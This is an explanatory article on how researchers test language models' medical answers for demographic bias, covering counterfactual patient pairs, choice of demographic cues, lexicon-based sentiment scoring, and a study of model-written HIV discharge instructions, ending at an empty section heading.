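# Testing medical answers from language models for demographic bias with word and sentiment measures, and what those tests miss

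## Two kinds of bias in a medical answer

Patients and hospitals now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce medical text. Researchers who test that text for demographic bias usually give a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, race or some other attribute, and compare the two answers. Many compare the wording, including how positive the tone is, which terms appear and how hard the text is to read. Others compare the medical advice. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other because they measure different things.

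### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of human writing. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given a patient's question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This process repeats several hundred times to produce a 300-word answer.

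The model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose the text so far is "You should see a doctor", and the model gives "today" a probability of 60 per cent, "soon" 30 per cent and "if" 10 per cent. About one run in ten will continue with "if" and probably list conditions, so a single draw can change much of what follows. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Even at the lowest temperature, small numerical differences in the computation can occasionally change an answer.

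The variation is large in practice. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two models write 36,000 invented patient cases, running each prompt 100 times. They measured word overlap between pairs of cases in the same group by dividing the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.35, and fewer than one pair in a thousand scored above 0.8. Two answers about two patients will therefore almost always differ somewhere, whether or not the patients' attributes affected them.

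### The medical texts that models now write

Answering patients' questions is the most visible medical use of language models. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32 per cent of adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) lists self-diagnosis and help with laboratory results among their reasons. Health was also the most common subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, accounting for one in ten of the 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a dedicated space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Sharing records matters for bias because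 a record usually contains the patient's age and sex, and often race, even when the patient's question mentions none of them.

Models also write for and about hospital patients. Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, reported that researchers at Stony Brook University found AI-written plans for care after a hospital stay simpler and more concise than those of doctors. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a model inside the record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. During the pilot, summarising records, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70 per cent of use. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* lists triage by nurses, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, among the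 tasks that models now support.

### One patient, two ways to be unfair

In an invented example, a 58-year-old patient tells a chatbot about two days of chest tightness that comes on when climbing stairs and eases with rest. The message has two versions, identical except that one comes from a man and the other from a woman. The answers below mention an ECG, which is a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

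| | Answer to the man | Answer to the woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording bias | "Tightness that comes on with effort can mean the heart is short of blood. Go to an emergency department today for an ECG and a blood test." | "This must be very upsetting, and worry can make tightness feel worse. Still, go to an emergency department today for an ECG and a blood test." |
| Recommendation bias | "Tightness that comes on with effort can have several causes. Go to an emergency department today for an ECG and a blood test." | "Tightness that comes on with effort can have several causes. See your family doctor this month for an ECG and a blood test." |

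Wording bias is an unjustified difference between patient groups in the tone, word choice, emphasis or difficulty of a text. In the first pair, both patients are told to go to hospital today for the same tests, but the woman's answer refers to a worry she never mentioned and leaves out her heart. Recommendation bias is an unjustified difference between patient groups in the urgency, tests, drugs or referral advised. In the second pair, the only change is from "Go to an emergency department today" to "See your family doctor this month". Neither phrase is warm, cold or insulting, so the tone stays the same, but the change could leave the woman's heart condition untreated for several weeks.

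Both definitions depend on the word "unjustified". A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain should usually get a pregnancy test and a man should not, so that difference is medically justified. The two kinds of bias can also be hard to tell apart when answers differ in emphasis. "It may be worth getting this looked at today" and "Go now" both recommend care the same day, but some patients will act only on the blunter one. A workable rule is to compare the plans a clinician would write down after reading each answer and, if they match, to treat the difference as one of wording.

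Published tallies of bias often combine differences in wording with differences in care. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies, all of models from 2024 or earlier, and counted 22 that found demographic bias. The 22 include a study in which models simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the racial context in the prompt, and another in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. Neither kind's rate can be worked out from the total, and Omar and colleagues warn that studies with negative results are published less often.

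A third kind of bias, which neither definition covers, appears in the patients that models invent. Docking and colleagues had two models write sample cases of 18 diseases. Both models made the patient Black more often than US disease statistics warrant, by a median of 44 percentage points for one and 31 for the other.

### Why researchers expected wording to carry bias

Language models learn from human writing, so they can reproduce habits that are common in it. Researchers have looked for such habits in clinicians' notes. The largest word-count study, *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022), analysed 1,851,281 notes containing some 502 million words. Doctors, nurses and other staff wrote them about critical care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

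Markowitz scored every note with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into fixed categories. "The patient is in bad health" has six words, one of which ("bad") is on the negative emotion list, so the sentence scores 16.67 per cent for negative emotion. He then compared groups with a statistical model that allowed each patient, hospital stay, diagnosis and note writer a separate baseline, so that differences between writers or diagnoses would not be mistaken for differences between men and women.

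Notes about women contained more emotion words, both positive (2.15 per cent of words, against 2.13 for men) and negative (1.41 against 1.39). Notes about men contained more words for the body (1.90 against 1.86). All three gaps passed the significance threshold of P < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce gaps that large, but they are tiny. In notes averaging 271 words, they amount to about one extra negative word in every 18 notes about women and one extra body word in every nine notes about men. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06 per cent of the variation in any of the six measures. Of the 50 most common content words in notes about men, 48 were also in the top 50 for women.

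The differences by ethnicity were clearer. Body words made up 1.79 per cent of the text for Black patients, 1.87 for White patients and 1.97 for Asian patients. The word "pain" appeared in 22.66 per cent of notes about White patients, 19.77 per cent of those about Black patients and 14.73 per cent of those about Asian patients. The difference in the use of "pain" is the most striking in the study, but the figures are not adjusted for why patients were in intensive care, which could explain some of it.

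Markowitz takes the extra emotion words about women as a sign that clinicians see women as emotional, and the smaller number of emotion words about Black and Asian patients as a sign that clinicians overlook their pain. He argues that more of a feature can signal bias toward one group and less of it bias toward another. This may be true, but then word counts alone can't show whether clinicians are biased, because a gap in either direction could be read as bias.

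There are other reasons for caution. The data are observational and come from a single hospital, with no information on the gender or ethnicity of the note writers. The patients' ages were also missing, and infants seem to have been labelled as men. The sample note for a Black "man" describes an infant, and the one for a White "man" mentions gas and discomfort from circumcision. LIWC counts "pain" as negative emotion, although in intensive care it is mostly a symptom. It also counts "lead", an electrode connection in a heart tracing, as a sign of mental effort. Markowitz adds that clinicians may be echoing how their patients talk, and he leaves open whether any of these differences led to different treatment.

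Researchers who looked for disparaging language in particular, starting from lists of stigmatising words, found larger relative gaps:

- Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for descriptions such as "noncompliant" or "aggressive". Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having at least one in their notes, after adjustment for health, insurance and other characteristics.
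- Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising terms in 2.5 per cent of 48,651 admission notes. The rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients.
- Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked through 13 million notes for language that casts doubt on the patient, such as "claims" or "poor historian". Only 0.82 per cent of notes had any. The odds were 1.29 times as high for Black as for White patients, and lower for Asian patients, at 0.85 times.

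The scoring alone probably doesn't explain effects of this size, because two of the three teams trained a classifier to distinguish "noncompliant patient" from phrases like "non-compliant balloon".

Sun and colleagues caution that "noncompliant" may describe a patient who could not afford the drugs. Wording can also affect care, at least when the readers are human. They cite an experiment in which clinicians who read a stigmatising note about a hypothetical patient planned less aggressive pain treatment than those who read a neutral one.

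Nursing notes can reveal a patient's race even after explicit mentions of it are removed. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted these mentions from notes at two hospitals and trained models to guess whether each patient was Black or White. Given one Black and one White patient, the best model ranked them correctly 83 per cent of the time at one hospital and 78 per cent at the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Forty-two physicians who read ten of the notes were right 54 per cent of the time, but the model did no better on those ten, because the team had picked four notes that it got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure.

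The same team then simulated a biased treatment decision and trained a simple model on it, using the notes with race removed. When White patients in the training data got the treatment 10 percentage points more often, the model's recommendations differed by race by 3 points. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, they differed by nearly 10. Although the bias was simulated, the model reproduced part of it from the wording of real notes.

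Reasoning from hospital notes to chatbots is still partly an analogy, because the notes are confidential and a general-purpose model has probably been trained on few of them. The link is more direct when a model summarises a patient's record, because the input then includes the clinicians' own phrases.

### What a lexical test consists of

A lexical test compares texts by the words they contain, using counts, word lists or scores built from them. Such tests can handle large amounts of text. At one minute per note, a clinician would need about 15 working years to read the notes Markowitz scored by computer. The same text also gets the same score every time, which a panel of readers can't guarantee, and anyone with the software can repeat the work. Methods that account for context need more labour. Sun and colleagues had to label 6,818 sentences by hand before their classifier could work.

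Language models also allow something that hospital archives cannot. No two real patients differ in their race alone, but a researcher can write two who do. A lexical test of a model builds on this, in four steps:

1. Matched inputs. The researcher writes counterfactual pairs, cases that are identical except for one patient attribute, and collects the model's answer to each.
2. A score. Software turns every answer into a number, such as the share of negative words or an estimate of reading difficulty.
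3. A statistical comparison. The researcher checks whether the scores differ between groups by more than the run-to-run variation of the model would produce.
4. An interpretation. Someone has to decide whether the difference is unjustified, and whether one extra negative word in 18 notes, or its equivalent in a chatbot's answers, would matter to a patient.

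## Making patient versions that differ in one attribute

A tester can write matched inputs by changing "man" to "woman" in a case, then send both versions to the model. The change often alters something else as well, and the effect of that extra difference can be mistaken for bias.

### Building a pair

A test case is useful only if the model has to work out the answer itself. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. Their pilot cases included the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models copied this rating in every response, and the other two copied it in 83 and 61 per cent of responses. A copied number can't differ between groups, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room.

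Real records are another source of cases. Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,368 short cases from the records of a Boston hospital for *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage. Each gives the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history and drugs, plus an invented first name because the records contain none. The cases omit much of what a triage nurse would see, including whether the patient can walk.

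The next step is to swap the attribute. Find-and-replace is risky, since replacing every "white" with "Black" turns "white blood cell count" into "Black blood cell count". Researchers therefore often have a language model rewrite the case. The instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) are to exchange pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", shorthand such as "28F" and family nouns such as "wife" and "husband", and to leave all other medical content as written. Even a careful rewrite can go wrong, as these invented examples show.

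| Original | Swapped version | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She had breast cancer in 2015." | "He had breast cancer in 2015." | Breast cancer is rare in men, so the model may add advice about genetic testing. |
| "Her mother had breast cancer." | "His father had breast cancer." | The swap changed a relative as well as the patient. |
| "He lives with his wife." | "She lives with her wife." | The patient's sexual orientation changed too. |
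| "Her haemoglobin is 12.5 g/dL." | "His haemoglobin is 12.5 g/dL." | The value is normal for a woman but means mild anaemia in a man. |

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) discarded pairs of care records whose sentence and word counts did not match, but all four pairs in the table would pass that check. Checking by hand finds more of them. *DeVisE* (2025) manually checked its edited hospital notes and found errors in about 5 per cent of the vital signs that a language model had extracted, and none in the demographic details, which came from structured data. For *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), physicians marked the phrases that decide each case, and those phrases stay the same in the "he", "she" and "they" versions. A clinician has to check the haemoglobin example because every word in it is correct.

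The researcher then generates several answers per version, since any single answer depends partly on chance. In the pain study, Young and Matthews ran each version of a case three to five times. Where the software allowed it, they gave both versions in a pair the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that chance would affect both alike. This reduced the variation for some models but did not help in half of the set-ups that accepted a seed. Repeated runs also let the researcher measure the noise floor, the share of cases in which the same prompt produces different outputs.

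A third version of the case, reworded but with the same patient, is a useful control. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9 per cent of 919 medical exam questions, while a harmless paraphrase changed 14.1 per cent. Without the paraphrase, a researcher could have attributed all the changes to gender.

Answers often repeat the patient's description ("As a 58-year-old Black woman, you..."), so a lexical test will find more uses of "Black" and "woman" in one group, even though the researcher supplied those words in the prompt. Deleting such labels before scoring removes most of the problem, but a program that deletes every "black" will also delete it from "black stools", a sign of internal bleeding.

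### Counterfactual fairness and its formula

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, supplied the formal definition behind these pairs. A decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid a, x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid a, x)$$

- $A$ is the protected attribute, such as sex. The patient's actual value is $a$, and $a'$ is any other value.
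- $X$ is everything else observed about the patient, and $x$ is what the record contains.
- $U$ stands for unobserved background factors that neither the attribute nor anything else in the record causes.
- $\hat{Y}$ is the system's output, and $y$ is one particular output.
- $A \leftarrow a'$ means setting the attribute to $a'$, holding the background factors fixed and working out what else would change.
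- $P$ is a probability, and the bar means "given". Both sides start from the same real patient, with attribute $a$ and record $x$.

The equation has to hold for every $y$ and every $a'$.

Working out what else would change requires a causal model. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Suppose that people of one race also buy more red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. If such a customer had belonged to another race, they might have bought a car of a different color and paid a lower premium. The premium is therefore unfair, even though the insurer did not use race to set it.

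Changing the words for a patient's gender leaves the rest of the record the same, even if gender affected what doctors wrote in it. For example, a woman's doctors might have put her chest pain down to anxiety but written "angina" for a man. The swapped record describes a man with a history of anxiety, so the test measures how the model responds to the word "man" and misses any bias already in the history. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that a counterfactual definition of fairness requires choosing which counterfactual world to consider. Researchers who swap words have chosen one in which the patient's past stays the same.

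In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) swapped identity words in online comments and required a classifier's scores for the two versions to differ by no more than a small margin, $\epsilon$. They described this requirement as narrower than full counterfactual fairness, but it needs no causal model of a person's life.

When the output is a price or a yes-or-no answer, many runs give the same $y$, and a researcher can compare how often each output occurs. With free text, the probability of any exact 300-word answer is close to zero for both patients, so the same answer may never occur twice. Two differently worded answers can also be equally good. Researchers therefore usually turn each answer into a score and compare the scores.

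Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, did this for tone. They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue a sentence about a friend 1,000 times with the friend as a baker and 1,000 times as an accountant. A sentiment program scored every continuation. Their condition for fairness is

$$W_1(P_S(x), P_S(\tilde{x})) < \epsilon$$

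where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the swapped one, and $P_S$ is the distribution of sentiment scores that each produces. $W_1$, the Wasserstein-1 distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. For scores between 0 and 1, it is the gap between the shares of answers above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The baker and accountant distributions were 0.13 apart.

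Comparing distributions can reveal differences that don't appear in the averages. If the two answers for a man both score 0.5 and the two for a woman score 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are equal but the distance between the distributions is 0.3. The researcher still has to choose $\epsilon$, and the result applies only to the quantity scored.

### Choosing the demographic cue

A demographic cue is whatever indicates the patient's group to the model. The patient with chest tightness from the previous section could appear in any of these forms:

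| Cue | Example | What else it may convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit label | "a 58-year-old Black woman" | That race or sex is the point of the question |
| Name | "Lakisha Washington, age 58" | Generation, social class, region |
| Pronoun | "She has had chest tightness for two days" | Little, but it can indicate only gender |
| Dialect | "I done had chest tightness for two days" | Region, informality, simpler sentences |
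| Postcode | An address in a mostly Black district | Income, distance to a hospital |

Explicit labels are the cleanest cue, but developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, sex or religion, so a label may produce a guarded answer that a subtler cue would not. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) includes an example in which a small Llama model declined to answer when a label or a name identified someone as Muslim, but gave a stereotyped answer when the only cue was a cultural attribute. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models favoured members of demographic groups less when names replaced the labels.

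The medical evidence for trained caution is thin. Young and Matthews expected models to give Black and Hispanic patients lower pain ratings when names implied race or ethnicity, and expected explicit labels to mask this pattern, but they didn't find it. On 50 clinician-written cases, Black patients received slightly higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 model set-ups with labels and in 12 of 17 with names. The median difference on the ten-point scale was 0.03 points with labels and 0.02 with names. The slightly larger difference with labels is consistent with trained caution, but Young and Matthews call this explanation an untested conjecture, and a gap of 0.01 points is too small to be much evidence for it.

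If each group has only one name, researchers can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. In the same study, Google's Gemma 3 model rated the other seven combinations of race and sex 0.13 points higher, on average, than a White man called Greg Baker. If he had been the only White man, the model would have seemed to treat everyone else's pain as more serious. Compared with a second White man, Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01 points. Young and Matthews did not formally test the gap between the two names, but the problem is easy to avoid by using more names. For the clinician-written cases, they used ten per group.

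Changing two cues at once can also hide which one matters. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews first swapped name and gender together. When the urgency rating changed, Gemini 3 Flash gave the less urgent rating to the woman's version 1.34 times as often as to the man's, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so 2.15 times as often. When they changed only the gender words and kept the name, the ratio fell to 1.00 for Gemini, meaning no preference either way, and to 1.57 for DeepSeek. A test that changed only the gender words would therefore have found no gender bias in Gemini. But such a test also creates patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and the mismatch may itself affect the answer.

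The largest comparison of cues is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or the law. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether to seek care, and the model could answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers indicated race through names, explicit labels, earlier conversations by users of that race or, for Black users, African American dialect.

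For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. Shifts from different lists of Black names correlated at about 0.99, so a long list gives stable results. Names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the race it indicated. Shifts for Black and White users with the same cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race with different cues.

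The apparent direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of cues produced opposite results for which race the model favoured, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A study with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. These reversals are less alarming than they sound, because some cues had close to a million prompts per task, enough to distinguish even a trivial difference from chance, and names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and White users.

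Part of the explanation is that models often fail to recognise the user's race from the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess it, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognised over 99 per cent of Black users from a label, but only 14.5 and 9.7 per cent from dialect and under 2 per cent from earlier conversations. A third model, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three. It may have been reacting to grammar or sentence length. Patients who write in that dialect get different answers whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the gap.

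Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately. For medical text, which cues are realistic depends on the product. Records given to a summarising program will usually include an explicit label, while the only cue in messages to a chatbot may be how the patient writes.

### When the answers should differ

A difference between answers is justified when the attribute changes either the appropriate medical advice or what the reader can use. Sex can change the likely diagnosis, so a woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test. Education can change the right vocabulary, so an answer might say "heart attack" to one reader and "myocardial infarction" to a nurse. But a difference in education doesn't justify giving someone worse information. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) cites an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models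 answered factual questions less accurately for users described as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States.

Medical opinion about what is justified also changes. Older formulas for estimating kidney function adjust for race, but the newer, recommended ones do not. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, found that Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, still recommended the older formulas, and that most of their raters did not mark those answers as biased.

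Many researchers exclude cases in which the patient's attribute could affect the correct advice. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric visits from their source records and left 22 other cases unpaired, including ovarian, testicular and prostate complaints. Tonneau and colleagues kept only health questions for which race and gender should not affect the advice. Exclusion makes the remaining differences easier to interpret, but it leaves the care of pregnant patients untested. It is also incomplete. The triage audit kept abdominal pain as one of its eight types of complaint, but abdominal pain has possible causes in women that it does not have in men, so some of the changes in urgency may have been correct.

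The alternative is to keep such cases and ask people whether the answers should differ. Garg and colleagues call pairs that should get different outputs asymmetric counterfactuals. Pfohl and colleagues had raters judge whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions would differ, how the actual answers differed and whether they showed bias. On pairs written by hand, physicians reported bias in 12.7 per cent of ratings and health equity experts in 18.3 per cent. Across all pairs, the equity experts were also more likely than the physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ, so the results depend partly on who the raters are.

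The procedure worked best when raters wanted the same answer for both patients. For those pairs, Pfohl's raters reported more bias when the actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the actual answers had no clear relationship with the bias they reported. It is harder to decide how different two answers should be than to decide that they should differ. In some fields, raters usually want the same answer for both patients. The palliative care specialists in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, by Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), wanted this in 91 per cent of their ratings.

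Language models are not yet a safe substitute for these raters. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), researchers assigned models a gender and asked them whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. Llama 3.1 called it relevant in none of the neurology cases when assigned a female gender, in a third when assigned a male one and in half when assigned none. GPT-4.1 called it relevant in 16.7 per cent of neurology cases under all three conditions. But for infectious diseases, with no gender assigned, GPT-4.1 judged the patient's gender necessary in 40 per cent of cases and relevant in only 20 per cent, which is contradictory because anything necessary must also be relevant.

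## Scoring the tone of an answer

Researchers usually score the tone of an answer with sentiment analysis, software that estimates how positive or negative a text is. Some of these programs look words up in a lexicon, a list of words with fixed scores. Others learn from texts that people have labelled.

### Averaging word scores

TextBlob, a free Python package, takes its main sentiment method from an older package, Pattern, which De Smedt and Daelemans introduced in *Pattern for Python* (2012). Pattern's lexicon has nearly 3,000 words, according to McCoy, Castro and colleagues, who used it in *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission* (2015). Most are adjectives common in product reviews, such as "amazing" and "irritating" (manual in Debian's *pattern-en.html*).

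Each word has three scores. Polarity runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and subjectivity from 0 (factual) to 1 (pure opinion). Intensity, from 0.5 to 2, determines how much the word strengthens or weakens the one after it. The code, which anyone can inspect in textblob-de's *Source code for _pattern.text*, then works as follows:

1. It looks up every word and skips those that are not in the lexicon. Counting them as zero would pull every score towards neutral.
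2. If an intensifier such as "very" comes before a listed word, it multiplies that word's polarity and subjectivity by the intensifier's intensity, up to the limits of the scale.
3. If "no", "not", "n't" or "never" comes before a listed word, it multiplies the polarity by −0.5. "Not good" therefore comes out as slightly bad. The subjectivity stays the same.
4. It averages the polarities of all the listed words, and separately averages their subjectivities.

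A negation still applies after a one-letter word, so "not a good sign" is scored as intended, but any longer word that isn't in the word list cancels it. As a result, "serious" counts as fully negative in "no signs of serious infection".

In the manual's example, a sentence about a bad film scores −0.34, the average of the scores for "surreal", "various", "ridiculous" and "seriously boring". "Various" expresses hardly any opinion, but it counts as much as "ridiculous". The manual gives the method's accuracy as about 75 per cent for deciding whether a film review is positive.

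### Adding word scores

VADER, another widely used program, adds word scores instead of averaging them. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed it for social media. Its lexicon has just over 7,500 entries, including slang and emoticons, and ten people rated each one from −4 to +4. In vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, "okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Hutto and Gilbert report an F1 score of 0.96 on tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

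The rules for context appear in the code by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. "Very" directly before a positive word adds 0.293, and before a negative word it subtracts the same amount. A negation up to three words earlier multiplies the score by −0.74. If the text contains "but", the program halves the scores before it and raises those after it by half. It then adds everything up to get a total, $x$, and squeezes this into the range from −1 to 1:

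$$\text{compound score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

The constant 15 controls how quickly the score approaches its limits. A single "good" gives 1.9/√(3.61 + 15), or 0.44. Ten of them give 19/√(361 + 15), or 0.98, after which more positive words barely raise the score.

### One instruction, three scores

A short discharge instruction might read, "Your recovery looks very good. The rash is not serious. Call us if severe pain returns." The lexicon below and its scores are invented, but the two columns of rules follow the real programs.

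| Word | Pattern-style polarity | Pattern-style subjectivity | VADER-style score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| serious | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| severe | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| pain | not listed | not listed | −2.0 |
| very | multiplies by 1.5 | multiplies by 1.5 | adds 0.293 |

Under Pattern's rules, "very good" scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, "not serious" scores −0.4 × −0.5 = 0.2, and "severe" scores −0.5. The polarity is the average of these scores, 0.6/3 = 0.20. The subjectivity is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.80.

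Under VADER's rules, "very good" scores 2.293, "not serious" scores −1.5 × −0.74 = 1.11, and "severe" and "pain" score −2.0 each. The total is −0.597, which gives a compound score of −0.15. This method therefore rates the instruction as mildly negative, while the other rates it as mildly positive. Without the noun "pain", the VADER-style score would be 0.34, so that word accounts for the difference in sign.

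The length of an answer can also affect its score. If the invented instruction were ten times as long with the same mix of words, its Pattern-style score would still be 0.20, but its VADER-style score would fall from −0.15 to −0.84. A model that wrote longer answers for one group of patients could therefore seem to use a different tone for that group when only the length differed. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* describes the compound score as a measure for a single sentence, so one remedy is to score each sentence and average the results. This gives 0.02 for the invented instruction.

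A bias test uses one tool throughout and compares its scores between patient groups, since none of these numbers is the true tone of the instruction. Even then, the tool detects only differences that involve words on its list.

### Learning tone from labelled examples

A trained classifier learns from labelled texts which features go with which label, rather than using a hand-made list of scores. TextBlob includes a simple naive Bayes classifier trained on positive and negative film reviews. Suppose "dull" appears in 4 per cent of the negative reviews and 1 per cent of the positive ones, while "moving" appears in 1 per cent of the negative and 3 per cent of the positive. If a new review contains both words, the odds that it is negative are 4 to 1 based on "dull" and 1 to 3 based on "moving". Multiplying these gives odds of 4 to 3, or a 57 per cent probability that the review is negative.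 The classifier ignores word order, so it counts "not" and "good" as two separate pieces of evidence.

SiEBERT is a much larger classifier that labels a passage as positive or negative. It is a language model that its developers trained further on labelled reviews and social media posts. Because it processes words in context, it can account for the "no" in "no signs of serious infection", which a lexicon often can't. But researchers can't trace its scores back to particular words, as they can with a lexicon.

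Unlike a sentiment tool, the Regard classifier measures how favourably a text portrays a person or group. A sentiment tool may score the invented sentence "The patient was delighted to get more of the pills he keeps demanding" as positive because of the word "delighted", although the sentence portrays the patient unfavourably. Portrayal scores suit summaries and notes about patients. They are less useful for discharge instructions, which mostly tell the reader what to do and don't describe anyone.

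It is also unclear whether any of these scores is valid for medical text, because the programs learned from reviews and posts or took their words from them. McCoy and colleagues chose a lexicon partly because a classifier would have needed medical notes that people had rated for sentiment, and they knew of no such collection.

### Discharge instructions for 100 patients with HIV

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, applied TextBlob to model-written discharge instructions. They randomly selected 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV and made a table for each, listing the patient's demographics, the main diagnosis and whether the HIV was under control. They then made four versions of each table, which differed only in whether the patient was labelled African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic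 White. Four models each wrote one set of instructions for every version, making 400 texts per model and 1,600 in all.

Besides polarity and subjectivity, Hanna and colleagues counted named entities, such as people, places and organisations with proper names. They calculated two readability scores and compared how often each model's most common words appeared in each group, leaving out words like "the" and "and". The table gives the test statistic for each comparison, with the P value in brackets.

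| Measure (statistic) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarity (H) | 0.94 (.82) | 3.19 (.36) | 1.45 (.70) | 3.38 (.34) |
| Subjectivity (F) | 0.04 (.99) | 0.67 (.57) | 0.40 (.76) | 0.30 (.82) |
| Named entities (χ²) | 34.26 (.55) | 58.41 (.047) | 52.15 (.22) | 48.75 (.22) |
| Reading ease (H) | 4.01 (.26) | 0.86 (.83) | 2.26 (.52) | 1.59 (.66) |
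| Reading grade (H) | 3.41 (.33) | 1.53 (.68) | 2.26 (.52) | 1.41 (.70) |
| Ten most common words (χ²) | 6.02 (>.99) | 14.87 (.97) | 13.51 (.99) | 12.27 (.99) |
| Fifty most common words (χ²) | 85.11 (>.99) | 84.09 (>.99) | 87.21 (>.99) | 93.21 (>.99) |

(The paper prints "P<.99" for five of the word comparisons, but the statistics imply values above .99.)

All three statistics increase as the groups differ more. If race made no difference, F would average about 1, and H would average about 3 for four groups. The values for polarity and subjectivity are all close to or below those averages. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below .05.

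Only one of the 28 comparisons, the entity counts for GPT-4, reached that threshold (P = .047). Hanna and colleagues then compared the four groups in pairs. Because running six tests raises the chance of a false positive, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. No pair met the stricter threshold of about .008. Since 28 tests would produce an average of 1.4 significant results by chance alone, the single GPT-4 result is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

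The four groups differed less in their use of common words than they would by chance. For the fifty most common words, the χ² statistic would average 147 if the words in each group were independent random draws from the same source, but the four values lie between 84 and 93. This is probably because all four groups contained the same 100 cases and the models filled in a structure that the prompt prescribed.

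### The 2023 pilot

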